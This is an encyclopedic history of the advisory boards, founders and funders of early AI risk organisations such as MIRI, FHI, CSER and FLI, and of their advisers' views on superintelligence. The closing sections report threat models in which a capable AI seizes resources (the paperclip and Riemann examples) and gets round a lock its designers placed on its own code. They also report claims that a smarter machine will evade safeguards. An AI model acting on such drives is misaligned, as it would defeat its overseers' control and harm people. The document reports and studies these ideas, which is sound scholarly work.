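# Advisory boards and intellectual networks of the early AI risk organisations

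## The early institutes and the ideas behind them

Between 2000 and 2015, a handful of small organisations in the United States and Britain began to study the danger that machines far more capable than people might pose. Most had few paid staff. Their listed advisers included philosophers, physicists, AI researchers, investors and even actors, and some were much better known than anyone on the payroll. An advisory board here means a list of outsiders who give an organisation advice or the use of their names but, unlike its directors, have no legal duty to govern it. Observers still disagree about what the advisers contributed.

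### From mailing lists to institutes

One forerunner of the AI risk organisations was the Foresight Institute, which Christine Peterson and the engineer Eric Drexler founded in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. By this Drexler meant machines that build objects molecule by molecule. No such machine existed, and the chemist Richard Smalley later argued that none could, but the institute worked on how to introduce the technology safely. The AI risk organisations later did something similar when they reasoned about what a machine that nobody had built would do and looked for precautions in advance.

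Many of the people involved came from a circle of futurists who called themselves extropians, after "extropy", a word they coined as the opposite of entropy. Max More and Tom Morrow started the circle's magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. *The Politics of Transhumanism* dates the extropians' email list to 1991. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the list probably mattered more than the institute's conferences. He remembers Anders Sandberg and Robin Hanson among its more thoughtful regulars. Both later joined Bostrom's institute at Oxford, Sandberg as a researcher and Hanson as a research associate.

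Eliezer Yudkowsky, aged twenty, posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the extropian list and two others on 1 January 2000. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute describes the Atkinses as internet entrepreneurs. The founders wanted to build an AI themselves, and declared on their tax forms that their purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In the Foresight Institute's notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky, who was also a "Senior Associate" of Foresight, said the long-term aim was to implement the singularity directly. In the Singularity Institute's first years he came to think that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality, and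 this danger gradually became the main subject. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013.

Eric Klien, who ran a web-hosting company, set up the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Its *FAQ* gives its mission as helping humanity survive existential risks "as we move towards the Singularity". The foundation's most unusual feature is its number of advisers. Its scientific advisory board reached 500 people in January 2008, according to its *Press Releases*, and its *Advisory Board* now gives a total of more than 3,000 across all its boards.

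Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. Its funding was a small part of James Martin's gift to the university, which totalled over £70 million, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its head, and that its first major project concerned the ethics of human enhancement. AI had worried FHI's members for years, but it became a core research topic only around 2011. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

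According to CSER (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge grew out of a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi between the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and the three men announced the centre in November 2012. They did not yet have premises or long-term funding, as the FHI post *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* explains. Eminent advisers were already signing up, but the first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, almost three years after the announcement, according to CSER's *About us*.

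The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded last. Its founders again included Tallinn, along with the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and Victoria Krakovna, then at Harvard, who coordinated its first volunteers. FLI's *Our history* dates the founding to May 2014, with a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an early set of slides, *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, Krakovna listed four existing bodies: CSER, FHI, MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Seth Baum and Tony Barrett had founded in 2011. She proposed that FLI create a hub on the American east coast and go beyond research into advocacy and conferences.

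It makes sense to end the early period in 2015, because large funders began paying for research that year, which makes it much harder to isolate what an adviser added. From 2 to 5 January, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and companies, and an open letter in favour of research on safe and beneficial AI followed. On 15 January, CSER (2015) reported that Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants, which FLI would administer. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended a further $1,186,000 for proposals submitted to FLI's first grant round, which was planned at about $6 million. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director that year, later called the conference the point at which academics began to take AI risk seriously. Soares had a stake in the field,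 so his account is weaker evidence of the change than the recorded sums.

### Superintelligence, existential risk and transhumanism

Superintelligence is machine intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in practically every domain, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify. The idea is older than any of the institutes. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could design better ones again, and human ability would soon fall far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. The argument also assumes that each improvement brings the next within reach. If the difficulty of finding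 improvements rises faster than the ability to find them, the process slows down.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom gave the term this wide sense in 2002. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* uses a narrower one, a risk that threatens the existence of our species. The two definitions differ on futures in which people survive but can never recover, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Machines that kept humanity alive but permanently powerless would be an existential catastrophe only under the wide definition.

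Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and restricted intelligence. More wrote the first definition in the modern sense, and his extropian version originally had a clear libertarian flavour. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to cover the whole political spectrum and win more academic respect. Bostrom's history of the movement is therefore an insider's account, but it usefully records a disagreement that outsiders often miss. Some transhumanists expected a singularity, while others thought that AI would probably never bring very sudden change. Transhumanism is an opinion about what people ought to do with technology, while belief in a singularity is a forecast, so a person can hold either without the other.

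### Three meanings of "singularity"

The singularity, in the broadest sense, is a predicted turning point at which technology, above all machine intelligence, transforms the world. Writers often use the word for quite different predictions. Yudkowsky (2007), in the short essay "Three Major Singularity Schools", sorted these predictions into three groups and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

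Advocates of accelerating change, among whom he put the inventor Ray Kurzweil, start from the observation that technology helps produce more technology. They argue that people expect too little change because they assume the next few decades will bring roughly as much as the last few did. In the strong version of the claim, progress also follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. Their favourite example is Moore's law, the rough rule that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years. At the slower rate, it grows 32-fold in a decade and about a thousandfold in two decades.

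The novelist Vernor Vinge represented the "event horizon" view, which holds that minds cleverer than ours will make the future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form, the view holds that nobody can predict anything beyond that horizon. The argument is that a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move, and by the same reasoning nobody can foresee the acts of a mind superior to their own. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity" in this sense, although Bostrom's history quotes an earlier passage, linked to the mathematician John von Neumann, about an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs.

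Yudkowsky sided with Good in arguing for an intelligence explosion. His core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In its strong form, which he compares to nuclear fission, the claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers an average of *k* others, a single first step leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … improvements. The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9, and the process then stops. If *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until it meets physical constraints. The analogy cannot show whether real research on machine intelligence would have a *k* above 1, which is an empirical question.

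The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky observes, but the strong claims conflict. Somebody who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe 2099 is predicting what, on the event horizon view, can't be predicted. They are also assuming that progress will keep its human pace after faster minds have taken over the work. Even an interested journalist could easily confuse the meanings. One who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 took him for a disciple of Kurzweil, and admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the conversation went badly.

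People who mean the same thing by "singularity" can still disagree about whether to welcome it. Good expected an intelligence explosion and wrote that the survival of man depended on building the machine that would start it. Almost fifty years later, Price and Tallinn took the same explosion seriously but feared that it might wipe out humanity. When the University of Cambridge announced CSER, Price compared people with gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their surroundings, not because humans hate them. Both sides "believe in the singularity" in Good's sense, but they differ over what would happen to people afterwards, which the argument for the explosion does not settle.

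### Directors, advisers and donors

The institutes' websites listed people with very different powers together. Members of a board of directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the budget and are legally responsible for the charity's conduct. The Singularity Institute and FLI, as independent charities, had boards of this kind. FHI and CSER belonged to universities, which held the final power over them. Bostrom's title of director at FHI meant that he ran the institute, not that he sat on a board of directors.

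Members of a scientific advisory board have no vote on spending or staffing and no duty to oversee them. Some read drafts, make introductions or start projects. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a scientific adviser to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), led a 2015 open letter on the economic effects of AI, according to FLI's *2015 a year in review*. Others may only let an institute list their names. Research advisers have a narrower role, and an institute lists them as people its researchers can consult on technical questions. They may influence the choice of a problem or method but cannot impose one.

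Some organisations kept the roles separate. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* has separate entries for the board of directors and the council of advisors, and Foresight Institute's *About* page lists people outside the staff under the heading "Oversight". The Lifeboat Foundation blurs the distinction by calling its thousands of advisers board members. It says that most organisations' advisory boards are too small to do more than give some advice, whereas its own members write reports and develop programmes. Krakovna put Lifeboat among the less active organisations and called its recent papers "few and irrelevant", so a long list of advisers is poor evidence of work done.

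A donor has no duty to govern and no formal vote, but can stop paying. Sandberg remembers that Martin, besides funding FHI, spoke up for it on his visits to Oxford and followed its research closely. Direct funding from the school that Martin had endowed ended in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, and new donors had to take over. One person could also hold several roles. Musk was an adviser to CSER when he funded the grants that FLI gave out, but the gift alone does not show whether it was connected to his advisory role.

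Every claim about the advisers' influence faces the same difficulty. A famous adviser may have changed an institute's course, or may have been listed only because of an earlier friendship that began in a taxi or on a mailing list. Observers therefore disagree about whether the advisers changed what the institutes studied, who paid for the work and who would listen. They also disagree about whether these people, who used the same word for such different futures, shared a set of beliefs at all.

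## Who sat on the boards and what they did

The institutes seldom dated their lists of advisers, and they used the word "board" loosely. In May 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute advertised the launch of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with four "board members". One of them, Jaan Tallinn, was a founder of FLI. The other three were advisers: the geneticist George Church, the actor Alan Alda and the Nobel laureate physicist Frank Wilczek. Working out who advised whom means comparing announcements, old web pages and press reports, and some gaps remain.

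### The Singularity Institute and MIRI

The Singularity Institute's first advisers are the hardest to identify. The best documented is Aubrey de Grey, a biologist who wants to cure ageing. According to his biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, he sat on the scientific advisory boards of both the Singularity Institute and the Foresight Institute. The undated biography presumably describes the years before 2013, when the Singularity Institute changed its name. De Grey also sat on six other scientific advisory boards, including those of Alcor, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, and the bioinformatics firm Biomind. According to another Lifeboat Foundation biography, Ben Goertzel oversaw Biomind while he was the Singularity Institute's director of research. He was therefore on the institute's staff, although people sometimes remember him as one of its advisers.

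Later accounts usually add the investor Peter Thiel, Christine Peterson and Nick Bostrom as advisers in about 2006 to 2011, and Ray Kurzweil as a director, but evidence from the time is patchier. Thiel shared a panel with de Grey and Yudkowsky at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit. The New Atlantis reported him saying there that once he had heard of the singularity, it was natural to get on board. This shows that he supported the institute, but not that he advised it. The crowd-sourced database LittleSis lists only an unspecified "position" for Kurzweil, so it does not settle whether he was a director.

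The paid staff were a separate and much less famous group. In February 2011 the institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that its full-time employees were Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar, Anna Salamon and a chief operating officer, paid about $36,000 to $80,000.

By the time Nate Soares had taken over as executive director in 2015, the publicly listed advisers had changed. An overview that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prepared for journalists named Stuart Russell and Bostrom as research advisers and Max Tegmark as a general adviser. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the leading textbook on AI. The overview left out de Grey, Thiel and Kurzweil, but it covered only "key personnel", so some older advisers may have stayed on. Peterson probably did, or else she came back, because a 2024 copy of the institute's *Our Team* includes her among four "spotlighted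 advisors", along with Russell, Victoria Krakovna and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

The Foresight Institute, where Peterson had started, kept more advisers from the older futurist circle. In July 2013 they included Kurzweil, the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart and Stewart Brand, according to SourceWatch's *Foresight Institute*.

### The Cambridge list

CSER's founders published a list of 23 advisers when the centre was still only a proposal. The fullest copy, *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2013), comes from a blog about "chemtrails" that reposted the founders' web page in July 2013. The blog is otherwise unreliable, but other reports support the list. The Independent, for instance, named Stephen Hawking, Church, the economist Partha Dasgupta and the former government chief scientist Robert May as members of the group.

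The founders' statement above the names is dated December 2012, but the list may be slightly later, because Vice's *Stephen Hawking Versus the Robot Apocalypse* reported that Hawking was joining on his 71st birthday, 8 January 2013. Thirteen of the advisers had some affiliation with Cambridge, including Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the technology investor Hermann Hauser. The ten "external advisors" included Bostrom, Tegmark, Church, the philosopher David Chalmers and Murray Shanahan, who worked on cognitive robotics at Imperial College London.

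Russell and the ethicist Peter Singer joined later. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed both in one undated notice. They had probably joined by 6 May 2014, when Moss (2014), writing for the Cambridge philosophy faculty, described Russell as a board member. Elon Musk's welcome notice is also undated, but he was an adviser by 1 September 2014, when the University of Auckland blog post *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014) mentioned him along with Tegmark and Hawking.

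A copy of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's staff page from January 2025 lists only three of the original 23 members as still on the advisory board: Robert Doubleday, Susan Owens and William Sutherland. All three were Cambridge academics or administrators when they joined, and none was a celebrity. Two of the founders, Martin Rees and Tallinn, had joined the board by then, as had the centre's director, so it included people who ran the centre as well as outsiders who advised it.

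### FLI's scientists and actors

Church, Alda and Wilczek were on FLI's board at its launch in May 2014. Hawking, Musk and the actor Morgan Freeman had joined by 12 January 2015, according to The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015). *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) announced that Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at Padua and president of the main international conference on AI, had also joined. Russell and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson were members during 2015.

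The only total is for 2017, when the scientific advisory board had fourteen members, thirteen of them men, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Future of Life Institute*. The article also adds the cosmologist Saul Perlmutter to the names above. The board was probably about the same size in early 2015, but someone may have joined or left in between.

Alda and Freeman seem less odd as members of a scientific board given their long experience explaining science to the public, which FLI wanted to reach. Alda had presented the television series *Scientific American Frontiers*, and Freeman had narrated and hosted a science documentary series since 2010.

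### Lifeboat's 1,500 members

The Lifeboat Foundation had famous advisers long before CSER or FLI existed. In the blog post *Scientific Advisory Board* (2006), a new member boasted of joining Kurzweil, the science fiction writers David Brin and Gregory Benford, and two Nobel laureates. One of the laureates was Wilczek, who spoke at FLI's launch eight years later.

On 27 August 2011 the Lifeboat Foundation (2011) announced its 1,500th adviser, John McGinnis, a professor of constitutional law at Northwestern University. It had divided its advisers among 38 sub-boards, averaging about 39 people each, on subjects from particle physics to space settlement. Since January 2008, when it had 500 advisers, the foundation had added roughly 23 a month, as many as CSER listed in total when it began.

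An institute can't consult 1,500 people the way it might consult three. Lifeboat credited its members with donations, educational videos, events and reports, and said some had joined the staff. It made this claim about the membership as a whole and didn't say how many of the 1,500 had done any of these things, so the claim would be true even if only a few dozen were active.

### Why FHI had no obvious counterpart

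FHI seems to have had no advisory board. Sandberg's account of the institute's early years does not mention one, although that does not prove there never was one. Other people did the jobs an advisory board might have done, including research associates, who were connected to the institute but not on its small salaried staff. One of them, Peter Taylor, started a network to bring scientific expertise on risk to insurance companies. Another, Robin Hanson, wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that FHI helped to start in 2006.

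The university also gave outsiders power over FHI. Professors from other parts of Oxford sat on the panels that appointed its researchers, which gave them more formal say over FHI than Hawking had over FLI. Sandberg recalls that this limited some of the choices, because candidates had to produce work that other academics could follow. The Oxford Martin School, FHI's first funder, expected it to study long-term questions that cut across the school's other institutes, and pressed it to show why its results mattered for policy.

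### Roles in early 2015

The table below lists the best-known people's roles around the start of 2015. A dash means there is no sign of a role.

| Person | MIRI | CSER | FLI | FHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Research adviser | Adviser | Linked, role unclear | Founder and director |
| Stuart Russell | Research adviser | Adviser | Adviser | – |
| Max Tegmark | General adviser | Adviser | Founder and president | – |
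| Jaan Tallinn | Linked, role unclear | Founder | Founder | – |
| Martin Rees | – | Founder | Linked, role unclear | – |
| Stephen Hawking | – | Adviser | Adviser | – |
| Elon Musk | – | Adviser | Adviser | – |
| George Church | – | Adviser | Adviser | – |
| Huw Price | – | Founder | – | – |
| Peter Singer | – | Adviser | – | – |
| Murray Shanahan | – | Adviser | – | – |
| Margaret Boden | – | Adviser | – | – |
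| Francesca Rossi | – | – | Adviser | – |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | – | – | Adviser | – |
| Frank Wilczek | – | – | Adviser | – |
| Alan Alda | – | – | Adviser | – |
| Morgan Freeman | – | – | Adviser | – |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founder and staff | – | – | – |
| Anders Sandberg | – | – | – | Staff |

The MIRI column is the least certain. It comes from the overview for journalists, which MIRI wrote after January 2015, since Luke Muehlhauser was still its executive director when he signed FLI's open letter that month. The three entries marked "role unclear" come from AI Watch, a database that Issa Rice maintains. AI Watch links Bostrom and Rees to FLI and Tallinn to MIRI, but its list of people by organisation does not distinguish advisers from employees or give dates of service.

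Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark each had a tie to at least three of the four organisations. Most of the others in the table had a tie to only one. Bostrom, of FHI, advised other organisations in the group, but FHI apparently took no advisers from them.

### Disciplines, sex and countries

AI researchers were a minority on the boards of AI risk organisations. Judging by the posts CSER listed, its 23 advisers included four philosophers, three physicists and three biologists. Only three had posts in computing or robotics: Shanahan, Sean Holden of Cambridge's Computing Laboratory, and the logician Dana Scott. The rest came from economics, law, environmental policy, business and other fields. This is partly because CSER also studied engineered diseases and climate change.

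FLI's advisory board had two actors and two AI researchers, Russell and Rossi. Both researchers were prominent in AI, so their opinions probably counted for more inside the field than the physicists' did. Still, most of the advisers were better placed to vouch for the subject's importance than to find a mistake in a technical paper about it.

Men filled nearly all the seats. The Cambridge list included three women: the philosopher Jane Heal, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Owens, who worked on environmental policy. FLI had one woman, presumably Rossi, among its fourteen advisers in 2017, and MIRI's overview named three men. Women therefore held four of the forty seats, though this count is rough because the lists come from different years and a few men appear on more than one. CSER later added the psychologist Alison Gopnik.

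The advisers also worked in very few countries. Eighteen of the 23 on the Cambridge list had their main post in Britain or belonged to the Cambridge group, and the other five worked at American universities. Chalmers divided his time between New York and Australia, and Singer between Princeton and Melbourne. Most of FLI's known advisers lived in the United States. The exceptions were Hawking, in Cambridge, and Rossi, who had posts at both Padua and Harvard. Nobody in the table worked in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

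### How the institutes found their advisers

In 2011, Price and Tallinn shared the taxi ride that led to CSER, on their way to a conference dinner in Copenhagen. Price told Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, that he realised he was sitting next to a founder of Skype, thought he had better talk to him, and asked what he did these days. Tallinn answered that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the risk from AI more seriously. Price was startled to hear this from somebody so successful in the computer industry, and the two met privately soon afterwards.

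Price then went to Rees, who was already known for worrying about threats to humanity's future. They arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge so that all three could meet, and when they did, they agreed to set up a centre. Price dates its beginning to June 2012, when its website went up. Rees's influence soon widened the project, which had begun as a conversation about AI, to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering.

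The founders seem to have looked for advisers in their own professional circles first. Price had a chair in philosophy at Cambridge, and two of the Cambridge advisers, Heal and Tim Crane, were philosophers there. Rees was a cosmologist and a former president of the Royal Society. Hawking was also a cosmologist at Cambridge, and May was also a former president of the Royal Society. These connections probably played a part, but Price told Hebden that the founders also deliberately chose very well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness".

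Later advisers had often spoken about the danger before they joined. When the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed Musk, it noted that he had highlighted the potential risks of advanced AI. It praised Singer for drawing attention to the importance of preventing human extinction. If a centre picks people who already share its concern, their later warnings don't show that it convinced them, and its concern can't have come from their advice.

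Tegmark assembled FLI's board, and he too could start with people he knew. He had been on CSER's list with Hawking and Church for more than a year before FLI launched. Wilczek and Brynjolfsson worked at MIT, as he did, and Church was at nearby Harvard. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek had also shared a byline on a newspaper article about AI weeks before the launch. It is less clear how FLI recruited Freeman, who had no obvious connection with any of the founders.

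### What the advisers did

Russell did the most publicly documented work. With Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at FHI, he wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a survey of useful research questions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), the document became the basis of its grant programme. An adviser had therefore helped to describe the research that FLI would pay for. Russell also worked with FLI and the AI researcher Toby Walsh on an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Russell and Walsh presented it at an international AI conference, and more than 20,000 people had signed it by the end of 2015.

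He seems to have had less to do at CSER. The centre promised that he would advise its research team on the safe development of advanced AI, but it had hardly any team for at least his first sixteen months on the board, until its first postdoctoral researchers arrived.

Public speaking was the most common activity. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) records that Alda moderated the discussion at FLI's launch, where Church talked about synthetic biology and Wilczek about autonomous weapons. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Bostrom gave a talk on superintelligence safety research at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. In September, FLI and CSER took Russell, Bostrom, Shanahan and Price to the London think tank Policy Exchange to discuss AI safety with an audience that included many MPs. According to FLI, Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at a United Nations event a month later.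 Hawking explained the case for beneficial AI at a Google conference and answered questions from the public on Reddit.

These appearances are good evidence that the advisers were active, but weaker evidence of what being an adviser added. Bostrom had just published a bestseller on superintelligence and would have received plenty of invitations without a board seat. Their writing raises the same problem. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed seven of its people, including Russell, Church and Gopnik, who had answered a question about machine intelligence for the website Edge, but they wrote those answers under their own names.

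The newspaper article of spring 2014 was more closely connected to the institutes. In it, Hawking, Russell and colleagues directed readers to four organisations doing serious work on the subject: CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. Three of its four writers, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark, were then advisers to CSER, and Tegmark was about to launch FLI.

Signing an open letter took much less effort. Boden, Hawking, Musk, Shanahan and all three of CSER's founders had signed FLI's letter on AI research by 11 January 2015, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Bostrom and Tegmark had signed too. The list of prominent signatories accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Church and Adrian Weller. At least seven of CSER's original 23 advisers therefore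 signed, and others may be in the complete list, which has thousands of names.

In 2015, more than 1,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed Brynjolfsson's letter on AI and the economy.

Musk paid for most of FLI's first grants while he was one of its advisers, and two other advisers received some of them. FLI recommended $342,727 for a project of Russell's and $275,000 for one of Rossi's. It also recommended $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom. Sixteen reviewers helped judge the applications, but the annual report doesn't name them, so an outsider can't tell whether any adviser helped choose the winners.

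The quieter kinds of help are much less well documented. According to its founders, FLI's local advisers came to meetings in the first months and a few others joined projects remotely. Nobody seems to have published minutes, and the lists of advisers do not give length of service or the hours expected. An adviser who read drafts or introduced a researcher to a donor would normally have done so by email or over dinner, leaving no public record. The title of research adviser at MIRI proves only that Russell and Bostrom had agreed to be available. Price, who was about to become a founder, made the most important introduction in this history, that of Tallinn to Rees.

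It is even harder to find anything that Dasgupta, Scott or Hauser did for CSER as advisers in these years. They may have helped privately or only lent their names. It is also unclear whether Freeman did more than lend his name to FLI. In January 2015, a sub-editor at The Register noticed that he had not signed the letter his own institute was promoting, and jokingly asked whose side he was on. FLI's *Morgan Freeman* lists his acting awards and his television series, which are presumably why the institute wanted him.

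## What the advisers believed about superintelligence

Joining an advisory board did not commit anyone to a particular view of the future. Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines and flourish. Eliezer Yudkowsky came to expect that machines would destroy humanity unless someone first worked out how to control them. Stuart Russell thought AI researchers should treat control as part of their ordinary work. Martin Rees worried about AI along with engineered viruses and other new technologies. Most of the advisers never gave a numerical estimate of the danger, and the views of a few are hard to classify.

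### Kurzweil and 2045

Kurzweil, who advised the Lifeboat Foundation and the Foresight Institute, made the most precise forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that computers would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. They would then improve their own design in faster and faster cycles, until people without enhancements could no longer follow technical progress. He called that moment the singularity and dated it to 2045. He expected people to keep up, because tiny robots in the bloodstream would by then have linked their brains to computers.

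The date comes from a calculation that AI Impacts reconstructed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil put the computing power of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or roughly ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each. In the early 2030s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add about 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶, so the yearly addition would be 10³⁵, a billion times the power of all human brains.

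It is unclear why the threshold should be a billion. As AI Impacts points out, adding a whole humanity's worth of computing every year in the 2030s sounds disruptive enough. The calculation also requires computing to become a billion times cheaper in about fourteen years, which means computing per dollar must double roughly every six months. In 2005 Kurzweil put the actual rate at one doubling a year. At that rate a billionfold gain takes thirty years, so the date depends on his further claim that progress itself keeps speeding up. He accepted that hardware was not enough and expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. But he never showed that this knowledge would arrive on the same schedule as the hardware.

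The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes Kurzweil as saying that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could not be stopped, so people had to quickly develop defences against their dangers. He thought a ban would drive the work underground and leave responsible scientists without the tools to protect anyone. He proposed a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to respond to new viruses.

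Kurzweil's answer on AI was less substantial. He argued that AI would share human values because it would be inside human bodies and brains, and so "it will be us". Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, asked which of us he meant, and suspected that it would be the rich and powerful first. Kurzweil had also written that no purely technical safeguard could work, because a greater intelligence would always get round the measures of a lesser one. Hibbard replied that engineers could try to design a machine that did not want to get round its safeguards, which was much closer to what the Singularity Institute was trying to do.

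Kurzweil kept to his view when other advisers disagreed with him in public. In 2014 Stephen Hawking warned that AI could threaten civilisation once it surpassed human intelligence, and Elon Musk gave similar warnings. Kurzweil replied that December in Time with *Don't fear artificial intelligence*. He argued that one or two billion people already had AI in their hands, so no small group would control it. He also pointed to the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, and said there had been no significant accidents in the 39 years since. He expected human-level AI in 2029, which left time to write similar rules, and he thought people had "a moral imperative" to realise AI's promise while controlling the peril. The Asilomar comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kurzweil himself had said that a greater intelligence would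 study the rules and look for a way round them, which bacteria don't do.

### De Grey's doubts

Aubrey de Grey was much more cautious than Kurzweil about the singularity, although he wanted technology to defeat ageing and reckoned that this would save 100,000 lives a day. According to *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007), a transcript carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he told the 2006 Singularity Summit that he was not sure the singularity would be a good thing. He thought progress might be too fast.

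De Grey advised the Singularity Institute mainly because he accepted its defensive purpose. Somebody might carelessly build a machine that improved itself very quickly and disregarded people, so the institute wanted to build a "Friendly" one first, which would keep treating people as important however much it changed itself. De Grey said nobody knew whether this was possible, but that it was worth trying. He could offer some past experience as an AI researcher and, probably more usefully, advice on getting good publicity.

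De Grey declined to give a date for the singularity because he no longer worked in AI. In his own field, he guessed that there was a 50% chance of bringing ageing under control within 25 or 30 years if funding was good, but said it could take 100. He doubted Kurzweil's schedule because he thought smooth progress depended on people continuing to care about it. He said aviation had gone from the Wright brothers to supersonic airliners and then slowed down because people couldn't be bothered to go further.

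### Disaster by default

Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about the singularity. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) describes Yudkowsky's excitement about AI turning to terror before he began writing with Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky still hoped for a good superintelligence, and much of his early work was about how to design one. The Singularity Institute's nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) recommended features for developers to build in. He did not think programmers should simply write in their own ideals, because one who built communism or libertarianism into an AI might sincerely but wrongly believe that this would make people happy.

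Bostrom illustrated the danger with a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. In another of his examples, a machine that has to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, rebuilds the solar system as a computer, including the atoms in the bodies of the mathematicians who wanted the answer. *Superintelligence* also has a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg, hoping to raise a helper, before any of them has learned to tame an owl.

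GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports Bostrom's view that the step from human-level to far superhuman machines could happen very quickly and end in extinction. He and a colleague, Vincent Müller, worked on surveys in which many AI researchers gave a substantial chance of human-level machines within 10 to 40 years. Jaan Tallinn told Huw Price that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

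### From playing chess to seizing resources

The case for disaster by default is that almost any goal, however harmless, gives a capable machine reasons to do harmful things, even without malice. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, later one of MIRI's advisers, set out the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference on human-level AI. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteract them.

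The transcript of Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives a shorter version. He begins with a chess robot that is intelligent only in the sense that it chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Improving its own software is especially valuable because it makes the robot permanently better at chess. If its designers locked it out of its own code, the robot would treat the lock as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden work.

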